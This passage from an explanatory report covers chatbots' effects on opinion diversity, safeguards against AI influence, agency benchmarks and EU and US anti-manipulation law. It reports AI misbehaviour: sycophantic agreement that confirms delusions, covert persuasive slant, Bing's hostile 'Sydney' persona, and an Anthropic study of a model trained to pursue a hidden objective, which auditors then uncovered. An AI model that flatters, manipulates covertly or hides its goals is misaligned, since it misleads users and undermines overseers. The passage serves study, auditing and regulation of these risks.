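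Economists have studied a more realistic version in which people also learn from one another. In DeGroot's model, everyone eventually reaches the same belief. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains Golub and Jackson's result that, in a large society, this belief will be close to the truth as long as nobody has too many connections. A popular chatbot, however, is connected to a large share of the population. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends DeGroot's model with an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, it learns from beliefs it has just influenced, and no way of weighting people's views reliably improves what society learns. If it updates more slowly, some weightings do. In the model, several local or specialised systems reliably improve learning, and replacing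 them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

### Opinions after talking to a chatbot

The most direct test of whether chatbots make political opinions more uniform found no sign that they do. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and voting, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers chose 65 proposals that other Americans had already debated in deliberative polls, in which a representative sample reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups.

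The chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had, which suggests that people were responding partly to relevant information. But the spread of opinion, measured as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls but hardly changed after the chats. The rise in spread wasn't clearly different from the change among people who discussed travel, so it is weak evidence that chatbots drive people apart. It is better evidence that the wedding-gift model doesn't describe political conversations, because that model predicts a fall in spread. If opinions had a standard deviation of 3 points, a single round at *w* = 0.1 would have cut it by 0.3.

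One likely reason is that these chatbots had no instructions to argue for a single answer. Two people can ask about the same tax and get different facts. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved closer together after a chat, but many of their decisions were about matters such as investments, where the same information could be useful to both sides.

The six models had very similar effects on people's opinions. Choosing between today's chatbots may therefore add less variety to people's opinions than choosing between newspapers with different politics.

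### The lock-in hypothesis

If people's opinions became more alike, they could still diverge again later. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade or vanish. They hypothesize that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn them again, until the public confidently believes something false and is hard to persuade otherwise.

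Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, who keep making their own noisy observations of some fact. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it has partly learned its belief from them, so they count their own evidence twice. The group fails to reach the truth if

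(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. Below the threshold, fresh observations win and everyone approaches the truth.

How low this threshold is depends on how the AI combines its users' beliefs. If it gives each of 100 people a weight of 0.1, it treats their combined opinions as ten times as strong as one person's. If it treats them as no stronger than one typical opinion, each weight is 0.01, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. Their analysis leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users.

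They then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" about contested opinions from a Reddit forum. The authority presented itself as an expert, but its only information was the agents' own beliefs. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that an AI instructed to be neutral had the opposite effect in simulated groups, weakening echo chambers and drawing extreme views towards the middle. Both studies used language models in place of people, and small changes to the models' instructions can alter the outcome.

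Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages. If newer models reinforce what people learned from older ones, this variety should start to fall faster when a new version replaces an old one.

On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could study. But variety over the whole period fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant. People may also have started using the new versions for different tasks. Their questions to a chatbot can also change without their beliefs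 changing, since a person who stops asking about religion may be as devout as before. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and call for randomised experiments.

### Gradual disempowerment through culture

People could also lose control of their norms without those norms becoming uniform. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument about culture assumes that beliefs, customs, stories and values compete to spread, much as organisms do. Some spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But all of them have needed people to pass them on, and communities that adopted very destructive ideas tended to fail, which has limited how harmful a culture could become.

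AI could remove this limit by creating, choosing and passing on culture in people's place. People have reasons to let it. AI companions offer patience and affection that other people can't always supply, AI-made songs and stories are cheap and personalized, and anyone who avoids AI may find it harder to take part in public life. Ideas that AI systems can easily process and repeat would then have an advantage, whether or not they were good for people. AI could also test new ideologies or addictive entertainment faster than societies learn to resist them.

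Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and gave moody, defensive or hostile replies. Users posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Sydney spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it, and other companies' models can now adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting.

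The AI researcher Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still control culture as consumers, provided they keep most of the wealth. AI might produce nearly every film and article, but people would decide which to pay for. Those who fell for harmful culture would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing. He accepts that culture will lose an old constraint once economies no longer need human labour, but thinks gradual change would give people time to notice and respond.

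This reply is weak because culture also shapes what consumers want. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about culture in general, noting that many earlier societies would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If AI-made culture gradually led people to value convenience over independence, they would pay for more of it and believe they were flourishing. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* adds that critics often assume one part of society will protect another, for example that wealthy consumers will protect culture or that governments will protect people's wealth, when AI would reduce the need for people in all of these parts at once.

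Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, as the Luddites did by breaking machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers did by striking for rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries with different laws and institutions to follow different paths, which would make a single worldwide outcome less likely. The decline of "delve" is a small example of people backing away from a word they had come to associate with AI. The objection is weaker where people don't see a change coming, or where they like it. A guest who gives £57 at a wedding has no reason to think of AI, whereas textile workers knew which machines threatened their wages.

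### Mediation and mass media

Sometimes people want help to agree. Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that read the opinions of small British groups on divisive questions, drafted a statement the group might accept and revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements reflected both the majority view and minority criticisms. This process makes opinions more uniform, but members can see the disagreement, object to the draft and reject the result. By contrast, a person who asks a chatbot alone doesn't learn what others asked or how it answered them.

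Exposure to more views can make people more alike. If everyone in one village supports a new wind farm and everyone in the next opposes it, a chatbot that gives each village the other's arguments exposes individuals to more views while making the two villages more similar. Whether that is a loss depends partly on whether people had a fair chance to weigh the reasons that changed their minds.

Mass media made people more alike long before chatbots. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) studied the spread of the Brazilian television network Globo, whose soap operas mostly showed small families. Women in areas that received its signal later had fewer children, and parents there were more likely to name children after the characters. Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots to early broadcasting because both connect a few sources to a huge audience. But everyone in a Brazilian town could watch the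 same episode and argue about it the next day. Chatbots give advice in private and word it differently each time, so critics and neighbours may find it harder to see that millions of people are getting similar suggestions.

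## Safeguards in design, training and use, and how well they work

Warning people that an AI system may be influencing them, which they might not notice on their own, has done very little in the experiments on AI writing. Warnings take almost no effort to add and leave users free to decide, but the remedies that do more tend to make AI slower or less pleasant to use.

### Warnings and disclaimers

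In their second autocomplete experiment, Sterling Williams-Ceci and her colleagues told some people before they wrote, and others straight afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither message reduced the shift in people's opinions, Dolan reports. Science News compares the wording to the disclaimers that chatbots such as ChatGPT already carry. The result surprised the researchers because warnings and debriefs have given people some protection against misinformation, Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

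Röttger and colleagues tested disclaimers on 669 writers, who had to click through a pop-up before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. One version mentioned effects that writers like, such as clearer text, another mentioned effects they dislike, such as that AI "tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", and a third mentioned both. Writers who saw no disclaimer edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred them to their own 57.8% of the time, and none of the disclaimers reliably changed either figure. Each version went to fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect.

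Röttger and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers accept distorted text. The pop-up described what AI tends to do, but didn't show writers whether it had done so in the paragraph in front of them. A writer who reads that AI can make people seem extreme may see nothing extreme in her own draft and accept it.

People can enjoy a computer's praise even when they know it is empty. In *Silicon Sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) told some people that a computer's compliments had nothing to do with the quality of their work. These people felt about as good about themselves and the computer as people who thought the praise was sincere.

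### Why warnings work better against false news

A person who learns that a headline may be false can look it up. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* reports that *lateral reading*, which means leaving a web page to see what other sources say about it, has helped people tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. The same review finds mixed results for training people to recognise their own biases. Fact-checking does not reveal slant caused by the suggestions that autocomplete leaves out. For example, looking up a suggestion that social media exposes teenagers to bullying will only confirm it, because it is true.

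Psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argue in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994) that people can undo an unwanted influence only if they know about it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and can adjust their judgement. A warning that an AI assistant is biased tells people about the influence and may make them want to correct it. But it doesn't tell a writer how far the assistant has shifted her view of the death penalty, so she can't know how much to correct.

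Bhat and colleagues point out that people accept AI text more readily when it is the default and they feel in control. By the time a writer is debriefed about the bias, she has worked the suggestions into her own essay and would have to argue against it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would need to appear next to each biased suggestion, while the writer is still deciding what to do with it.

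Warnings that an AI model is biased reduce its persuasiveness more when they say it favours people's political opponents. In the experiment on economic misconceptions in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a conversation with ChatGPT lowered people's agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read the strongest warning that the model favoured the other party, the drop was 0.86 points, or 28% less, and they wrote more and argued more. A vaguer notice, which mentioned a bias without saying whom it favoured, weakened persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did. This fits Wilson and Brekke's point that people need to know the direction of a bias to correct for it.

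Even so, the warning left most of the effect in place. Where it worked, it kept people from accepting an accurate correction. Among those who had strongly believed the misconception, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% with the strongest warning.

### Answering before the AI does

Some designs make people think before they can use the AI's answer. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites them as a way to reduce over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people making decisions about nutrition. People had to click to see the AI's recommendation, commit to their own answer first, or wait while the system appeared to work. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings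 to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were already better at rejecting wrong answers, so the safeguard may do less for the people who are more likely to accept them.

Safeguards can reduce over-reliance on AI without improving decisions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated numbers from images, first alone and then again after seeing advice from a language model. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain passages highlighted, or in a form that left the answer implicit. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to follow good advice. In some cases, people became more confident after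 wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and a disclaimer leads people to reject one in ten answers that they would otherwise have followed. If they reject right and wrong answers equally often, they avoid 2 mistakes but also reject 8 correct answers. Making people more suspicious in general helps only when the adviser is usually wrong, or when people can tell which answers to suspect.

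Answering first doesn't reliably protect people from absorbing a bias. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, the people who learned to see faces as sadder gave their own answer every time before seeing the program's. Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, nevertheless writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine", he told Science News. A developer could build this sensible habit into a writing assistant by keeping suggestions off until the writer has made a few notes, but it isn't known whether that would reduce the shift in opinion.

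A final "accept" button isn't enough to give users control. *When History Overrides Intent* argues that someone who can choose whether to use an AI-written text doesn't necessarily control what that text does. For example, a man who can only approve or reject an AI-written apology to his friend has less control than if he had first told the assistant what he regrets.

### Help that leaves the work to the user

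In teaching, there is better evidence for holding back the answer. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, giving hints instead of full answers largely avoided the harm to learning. In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) make this a general rule, "scaffold, do not substitute", where a scaffold is temporary support for a task someone can't yet do alone.

They also read 49 essays on AI and learning by students at three Swiss schools. In 39 of them, students linked reliance on AI to less thinking, and in 26 they described at least one kind of AI help that would support their thinking instead of replacing it. One student thought a tutor who held back the answer would make people think harder. There are too few essays, and the students' backgrounds are too similar, to show what students in general want. Nobody observed how these students used AI when a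 deadline was close.

Favero and colleagues think the rule should apply to any AI system that affects how people think, which is harder to defend. A tenant who asks whether her landlord must return a deposit needs the answer, and repeatedly asking her what she thinks the law is would only annoy her. The rule fits better when thinking through the question matters in itself, as it does for a student doing homework or someone deciding whether to leave a marriage.

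### Showing doubt, hearing both sides and paying for accuracy

A chatbot can also help people judge when to trust it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. More impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. The benefit depends on the AI expressing doubt when it is more likely to be wrong, because doubt about every answer wouldn't help people tell which ones to trust.

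Hearing two sides can help when a person can't check the facts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they couldn't read, while two AI models that could read them argued for opposite answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. But every question had a right answer, and one debater was always defending it. Two skilled debaters arguing over whether to raise the minimum wage may leave a person better informed but no closer to a decision.

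Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Ordinary users aren't paid for accuracy, but they could get feedback. A chatbot used for sports predictions or sales forecasts could keep a record of how its earlier answers turned out. It couldn't do this for advice on a quarrel, because the user may never find out who was right.

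### Why instructions failed and reranking worked

Röttger and colleagues also tried to fix the AI itself, in a study with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers. They targeted AI's tendency to make writers seem more politically extreme, because writers particularly disliked this distortion. The AI wrote from each writer's bullet points. Without any safeguard, it made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale.

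The simplest fix was to add a 113-word instruction telling the model that AI writing makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers object to this, and that the model shouldn't distort the writer's stance. Writers still seemed 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 without the instruction, and that difference could be due to chance. A model can follow an instruction only as well as it can judge whether it has done so, and it is hard to judge from the text alone how extreme a paragraph will seem to strangers.

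The second fix, reranking, supplied that missing judgement. Röttger and colleagues trained one model on thousands of reader ratings to predict what stance readers would see in an AI paragraph, from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (for it). They trained another to predict, from the bullet points, what stance readers would have seen in the paragraph the person would have written. The AI then wrote ten drafts. For each, the system calculated

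δ = |predicted stance of the draft − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own text − 50|.

δ is positive when the draft seems more extreme than the writer and negative when it seems more moderate. The system calculated a penalty for each draft by multiplying the size of δ by 0.688 when δ was positive and by 0.448 otherwise, then picked the draft with the lowest penalty. The multiplier was higher for positive δ because more writers objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. Suppose a writer's own text would score 70. A draft at 78 has a δ of 8 and a penalty of 5.5, while a draft at 60 has a δ of −10 and a penalty of 4.5. The system would choose the second draft, though it is further from the writer's own position.

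Reranking cut the extremity that AI added from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without reranking. The paragraphs also lost about 27% of the extra confidence and clarity that AI normally adds, and 17% of the extra appearance of knowledge. Readers who find a paragraph extreme tend to find it confident and clear too, so selecting less extreme paragraphs also removes some of the confidence and clarity.

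Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to build less distorting assistants unless someone finds a way to avoid this trade-off. That may be too pessimistic, since their system selected drafts by stance alone. A system that also scored clarity might pick a paragraph that is both clear and moderate, if the model wrote one. Almost half the writers still chose the reranked text over their own, and a company could offer reranking as an option.

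### Training on later judgements

Reranking works on finished drafts. A deeper change would alter what the model learns from, because people give a thumbs-up to answers that please them before they have seen the consequences.

Waiting to see the consequences of advice is slow, so Liang, Hu and colleagues simulated them in *RLHS* (2025). Raters saw a plausible account of what would happen after a piece of advice before they judged it. For example, a shopper who asks whether a television has some feature may like a chatbot's confident "yes", but not after he imagines unpacking the television and finding the feature missing. Models trained on these hindsight judgements were better at helping people reach their goals than models trained on immediate judgements, and people were more satisfied with them.

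Training a chatbot on simulated outcomes suits purchases because the outcome is clear. When a woman asks whether to move abroad or stay near her parents, the model has to predict her life in each place and how she will feel about it. A simulation like this can bring in the developer's values as easily as a direct answer can. For example, if the model tends to predict that people who take risks end up happy, training on its forecasts will teach the chatbot to recommend taking risks.

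Developers can check such forecasts against what happens to people. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) gave British adults a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. Three-quarters of them later said they had followed its advice, but two to three weeks afterwards they were no better off than people who had talked about something unimportant. A rating taken at the end of the chat would have missed this. However, follow-up surveys produce thousands of data points at most, compared with millions from a thumbs-up button.

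### HumanAgencyBench

Developers who want to support users' agency also need to measure whether their models do so. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours, using 500 user messages for each behaviour. One AI model wrote the messages, and another scored each reply by starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault, to a minimum of zero. For example, if a student asked for help without being given the answer, a reply lost 7 points for giving the complete solution and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

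| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoids manipulating values | Cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than money | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph with one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defers important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life choice | 39.2% |
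| Encourages learning | Wants guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintains social boundaries | Asks it to be, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The typical reply about a life decision expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on this test and xAI's 17.8%. Anthropic's models had the best scores overall but the worst on values, because they tended to steer people with unusual priorities back towards conventional ones.

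It is debatable whether all six behaviours support agency. If someone plans to turn down a better-paid job because the company's name isn't a palindrome, a friend will probably ask whether he is serious, and asking respects his agency at least as much as instantly agreeing. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to avoid triggering the models' safety training, but this makes the test a poor guide to how a model responds to ordinary disagreements about religion or family. They also acknowledge that experienced users may want an immediate best guess instead of a clarifying question.

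The researchers had 468 people rate 900 of the replies, and the raters disagreed about the scores as well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, individuals agreed with the average of the other raters at 0.32, and the AI scorer agreed with the human average at 0.58. The AI scorer therefore matched the average opinion better than a typical person did, but still only roughly.

The newest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from the summer of 2025, and there appear to be no later scores. The changes between versions may be more useful than the scores. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored 89% to 94% on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. On clarifying questions, 12 older models scored under 10%, while several of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. More capable models don't automatically support agency better, and an unannounced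 change in an update can undo an earlier gain.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as a training target. A model trained to earn them could learn to add a clarifying question to every reply, even when it didn't need the answer. The test also used single messages, while dependence develops over weeks.

### Tests with simulated users

A newer project covers more behaviours and longer conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. An AI judge checked 809 behaviours, some helpful and some harmful, across 48,540 conversations. The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%.

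The simulated users had instructions to put pressure on the model, so these figures don't mean that chatbots harm people in almost half of their conversations. But a tired or upset person can also put a good deal of pressure on a chatbot. The judge's ratings are another limitation, because they matched the majority of human experts in only 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed.

ImpactBench's main advantage is that outsiders run it. A doctor or teacher who can't program can propose a behaviour to test if they can justify it with evidence, and anyone can look up the conversations behind a score. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues concede that experts may disagree on where affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins. Publishing the criteria lets people see which view a score is based on, though it doesn't settle the disagreement.

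### Watching for influence after release

Jakesch and colleagues called in 2023 for closer monitoring of the opinions built into language models. The method Anthropic used on 1.5 million conversations can detect a chatbot confirming a delusion without people having to read users' chats. It is much less likely to detect a slant, because one or two sentences in favour of basic income, for example, look like part of a normal answer. Detecting a slant requires comparing many answers.

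Experiments with people can measure the slant's effect, but they need to be large. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. That is around 120 people per group for an openly persuasive conversation like the one on basic income, which had an effect of 0.36, and nearly 14,000 for the covert remarks, which had an effect of 0.034. Researchers can manage with fewer if they measure opinions beforehand, but a company that tests each new model on a few hundred volunteers will detect open persuasion and miss an effect as small as that of the covert remarks.

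Audits of the model's output avoid this problem because auditors don't have to wait for anyone to change their mind. The Dutch data protection authority ran such an audit with made-up voters. Auditors have to test the task people use the system for, because a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it edits text, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found.

A slant that appears only under rare conditions is harder to find. If a chatbot adds a biased remark to 3.4% of conversations, as the one in the field experiment did, a random sample of 100 will include at least one such remark about 97% of the time (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). If the remark appears in one conversation in 10,000, the chance falls to 1%. An auditor would then need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and could still fail to recognise it.

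Auditors are more likely to find a hidden problem in a model if they can examine its internal workings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed its training would reward, even where users wouldn't want it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; like most outside auditors, it could only chat with the model.

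### When users prefer the version that distorts

Most of these safeguards share the weakness that users like them less than the alternatives. People gave low ratings to the designs that made them think, found the more accurate chatbot less satisfying in the experiment by Naveed and Fain, and rejected more of the paragraphs that represented them better. A developer who adopts such a safeguard anyway is overriding many users' preferences, supposedly for their own good. Philosophers call this paternalism, and the usual objection is that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes.

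That objection is a serious one here. Writers saw both paragraphs, and about half of those who preferred the AI's said it reflected their opinion better. A company that overrules them has to claim that it knows their opinions better than they do, which fits poorly with protecting their agency. It would also make this choice for millions of people, according to its own idea of a good life. And users who find one assistant preachy can switch to another that flatters them more.

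The opposing argument is that someone who sends a paragraph that makes her seem more certain than she is also misleads its readers, and preventing harm to others isn't paternalism. This argument applies to AI-written opinions, reviews and letters to the council, but not to someone who privately asks a chatbot to decide what he should eat.

When a safeguard is meant to protect the user, the question is whether she knows what she is choosing. John Stuart Mill, a fierce opponent of paternalism, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that seizing a man as he steps onto an unsafe bridge doesn't really infringe his liberty if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and wants to cross anyway, others should let him. Mill assumed that a man who crossed after a warning would be knowingly taking the risk. The failed disclaimers make that less clear,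 because a writer who ignores one may have accepted the risk or may not have seen that it applied to her. One way to find out would be to show her how strangers are likely to read her draft ("most readers would think you strongly support this") and let her choose again. If she still preferred the draft, a developer would have little ground for overruling her for her own sake.

A middle course is to let people decide in advance how much help they want. A student could tell her chatbot in September to give her only hints, and a man who has come to rely on it for every message could ask it to make him write the first draft. Both would be following their own judgement. But if the student asks for the full answer at midnight before a deadline, the chatbot has to follow either the instruction she gave in September or the one she has just typed. She might choose a setting that takes until morning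 to switch off, so that her earlier instruction holds overnight.

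## Laws and company rules against manipulation

A developer that trains its assistant not to flatter may lose users to a competitor, but a law that binds every company removes that disadvantage. The European Union (EU) has a general ban on harmful manipulation by AI systems, while American states have mostly passed narrower rules on companion chatbots and election deepfakes. The largest developers have also written rules for themselves.

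### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways that cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office oversees chatbots whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms. National authorities oversee most of the rest. The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

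The fullest explanation of the ban is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They recommend reading the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are high. Under the guidelines, a system breaks the ban on manipulation only if four elements are all present and plausibly linked.

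The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the first draft covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice, and that the European Parliament pushed to add the other two. Despite the word "purposefully", nobody has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from the approval of human raters, which also teaches chatbots to flatter. But the Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

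The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means changing it substantially. An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour has changed, only that the system is likely to change it. It would usually consider how an average member of the affected group would react, as in European consumer law, but it can consider a particular person if the manipulation was tailored to them.

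**An impaired decision.** The system must appreciably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The European Commission includes interference with how people form opinions and beliefs. It also says that an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour, and few chatbot users know all of this. True statements can also impair a decision, since the Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that a company can mislead people by presenting accurate information in a distorting way.

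The resulting behaviour must cause **significant harm**, or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and may affect someone other than the user. One of the European Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. A companion app whose humanlike design keeps people chatting is legal, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. So is a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The budgeting chatbot that puts saving first would be legal for the same reason, although it is mildly manipulative by the definition used here.

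The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A housing company's chatbot that openly argues for new flats and gives accurate information would normally qualify.

### Two cases under the ban

The table applies the four elements to the covert remarks about basic income from the eight-week field experiment, and to a chatbot that sides with users in their quarrels because its training rewarded agreement.

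| Element | Covert argument on a policy | Sycophantic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably present, because the company hides its aim | Possibly present, if the developer did too little to prevent it |
| Material distortion | Doubtful, because the average effect was tiny | Possible, because people became less willing to make amends |
| Impaired decision | Arguable | Arguable |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for any one person | Unlikely in most quarrels, likely if it encourages a delusion or self-harm |

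The covert argument would probably be legal. If its effect of 1 percentage point was real and ten million people used the chatbot, about 100,000 more of them would take the company's side. The European Commission counts the number of people affected when it judges how serious a harm is, and recognises that harm to individuals can be combined with harm to society. But it says the effect on individuals must always be "material and significant", and a slightly more favourable view of basic income hardly meets that standard.

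Sycophantic advice is harder to judge because agreeing with the user can be trivial in one conversation and dangerous in the next. A man who doesn't apologise to his brother has probably not suffered significant harm in the legal sense, but someone who stops taking medication because a chatbot agreed that his doctors are plotting against him probably has. The European Commission gives the similar example of a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise without rest or water until some of them fall ill. It considers such a chatbot illegal if the provider failed to take suitable precautions, even if the harm was unintended.

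Much would therefore depend on what a developer could have foreseen. After OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025, no large developer could plausibly claim to be unaware of the problem. A developer could still argue that it had tested for sycophancy and reduced it, and an authority would have to decide how much reduction was enough.

### Amendments and related European rules

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

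In May 2026, the European Commission published its first review of the banned practices, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*. Most member states that took part saw no need for changes, largely because nobody had yet enforced the existing bans. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 companies, organisations and individuals who answered a consultation wanted new bans. One suggestion was to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging, which could create a false impression of agreement. The Commission decided that this didn't meet the threshold for a ban. It promised to monitor companion and therapy chatbots and addictive design, and said that existing bans already cover the worst cases.

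Enforcement is so recent that no decision applying the ban to a chatbot appears to have been published. Three other European rules may affect more systems:

- Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI. This helps someone who might mistake a chatbot for a person, but not someone who uses ChatGPT every day and doesn't know which way it leans.
- Political advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided and explicitly agreed to share for that purpose. They also have to disclose their use of AI in targeting. The rule covers advertising, so it wouldn't normally apply when a voter asks a chatbot about a party.
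- Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have to address the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation. This duty concerns the model as a whole, so an authority doesn't have to find a particular person whom the model has harmed.

### American laws and lawsuits

Texas has the American law closest to the European ban, but the Texas law is much narrower. Since January 2026, it has prohibited developing or deploying AI systems with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user to self-harm because its training had rewarded agreement, its developer would probably not have broken this law, since nobody intended that result.

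California and New York regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and requires the chatbots to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It also requires regular reminders to take a break for users the company knows are minors. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and California lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

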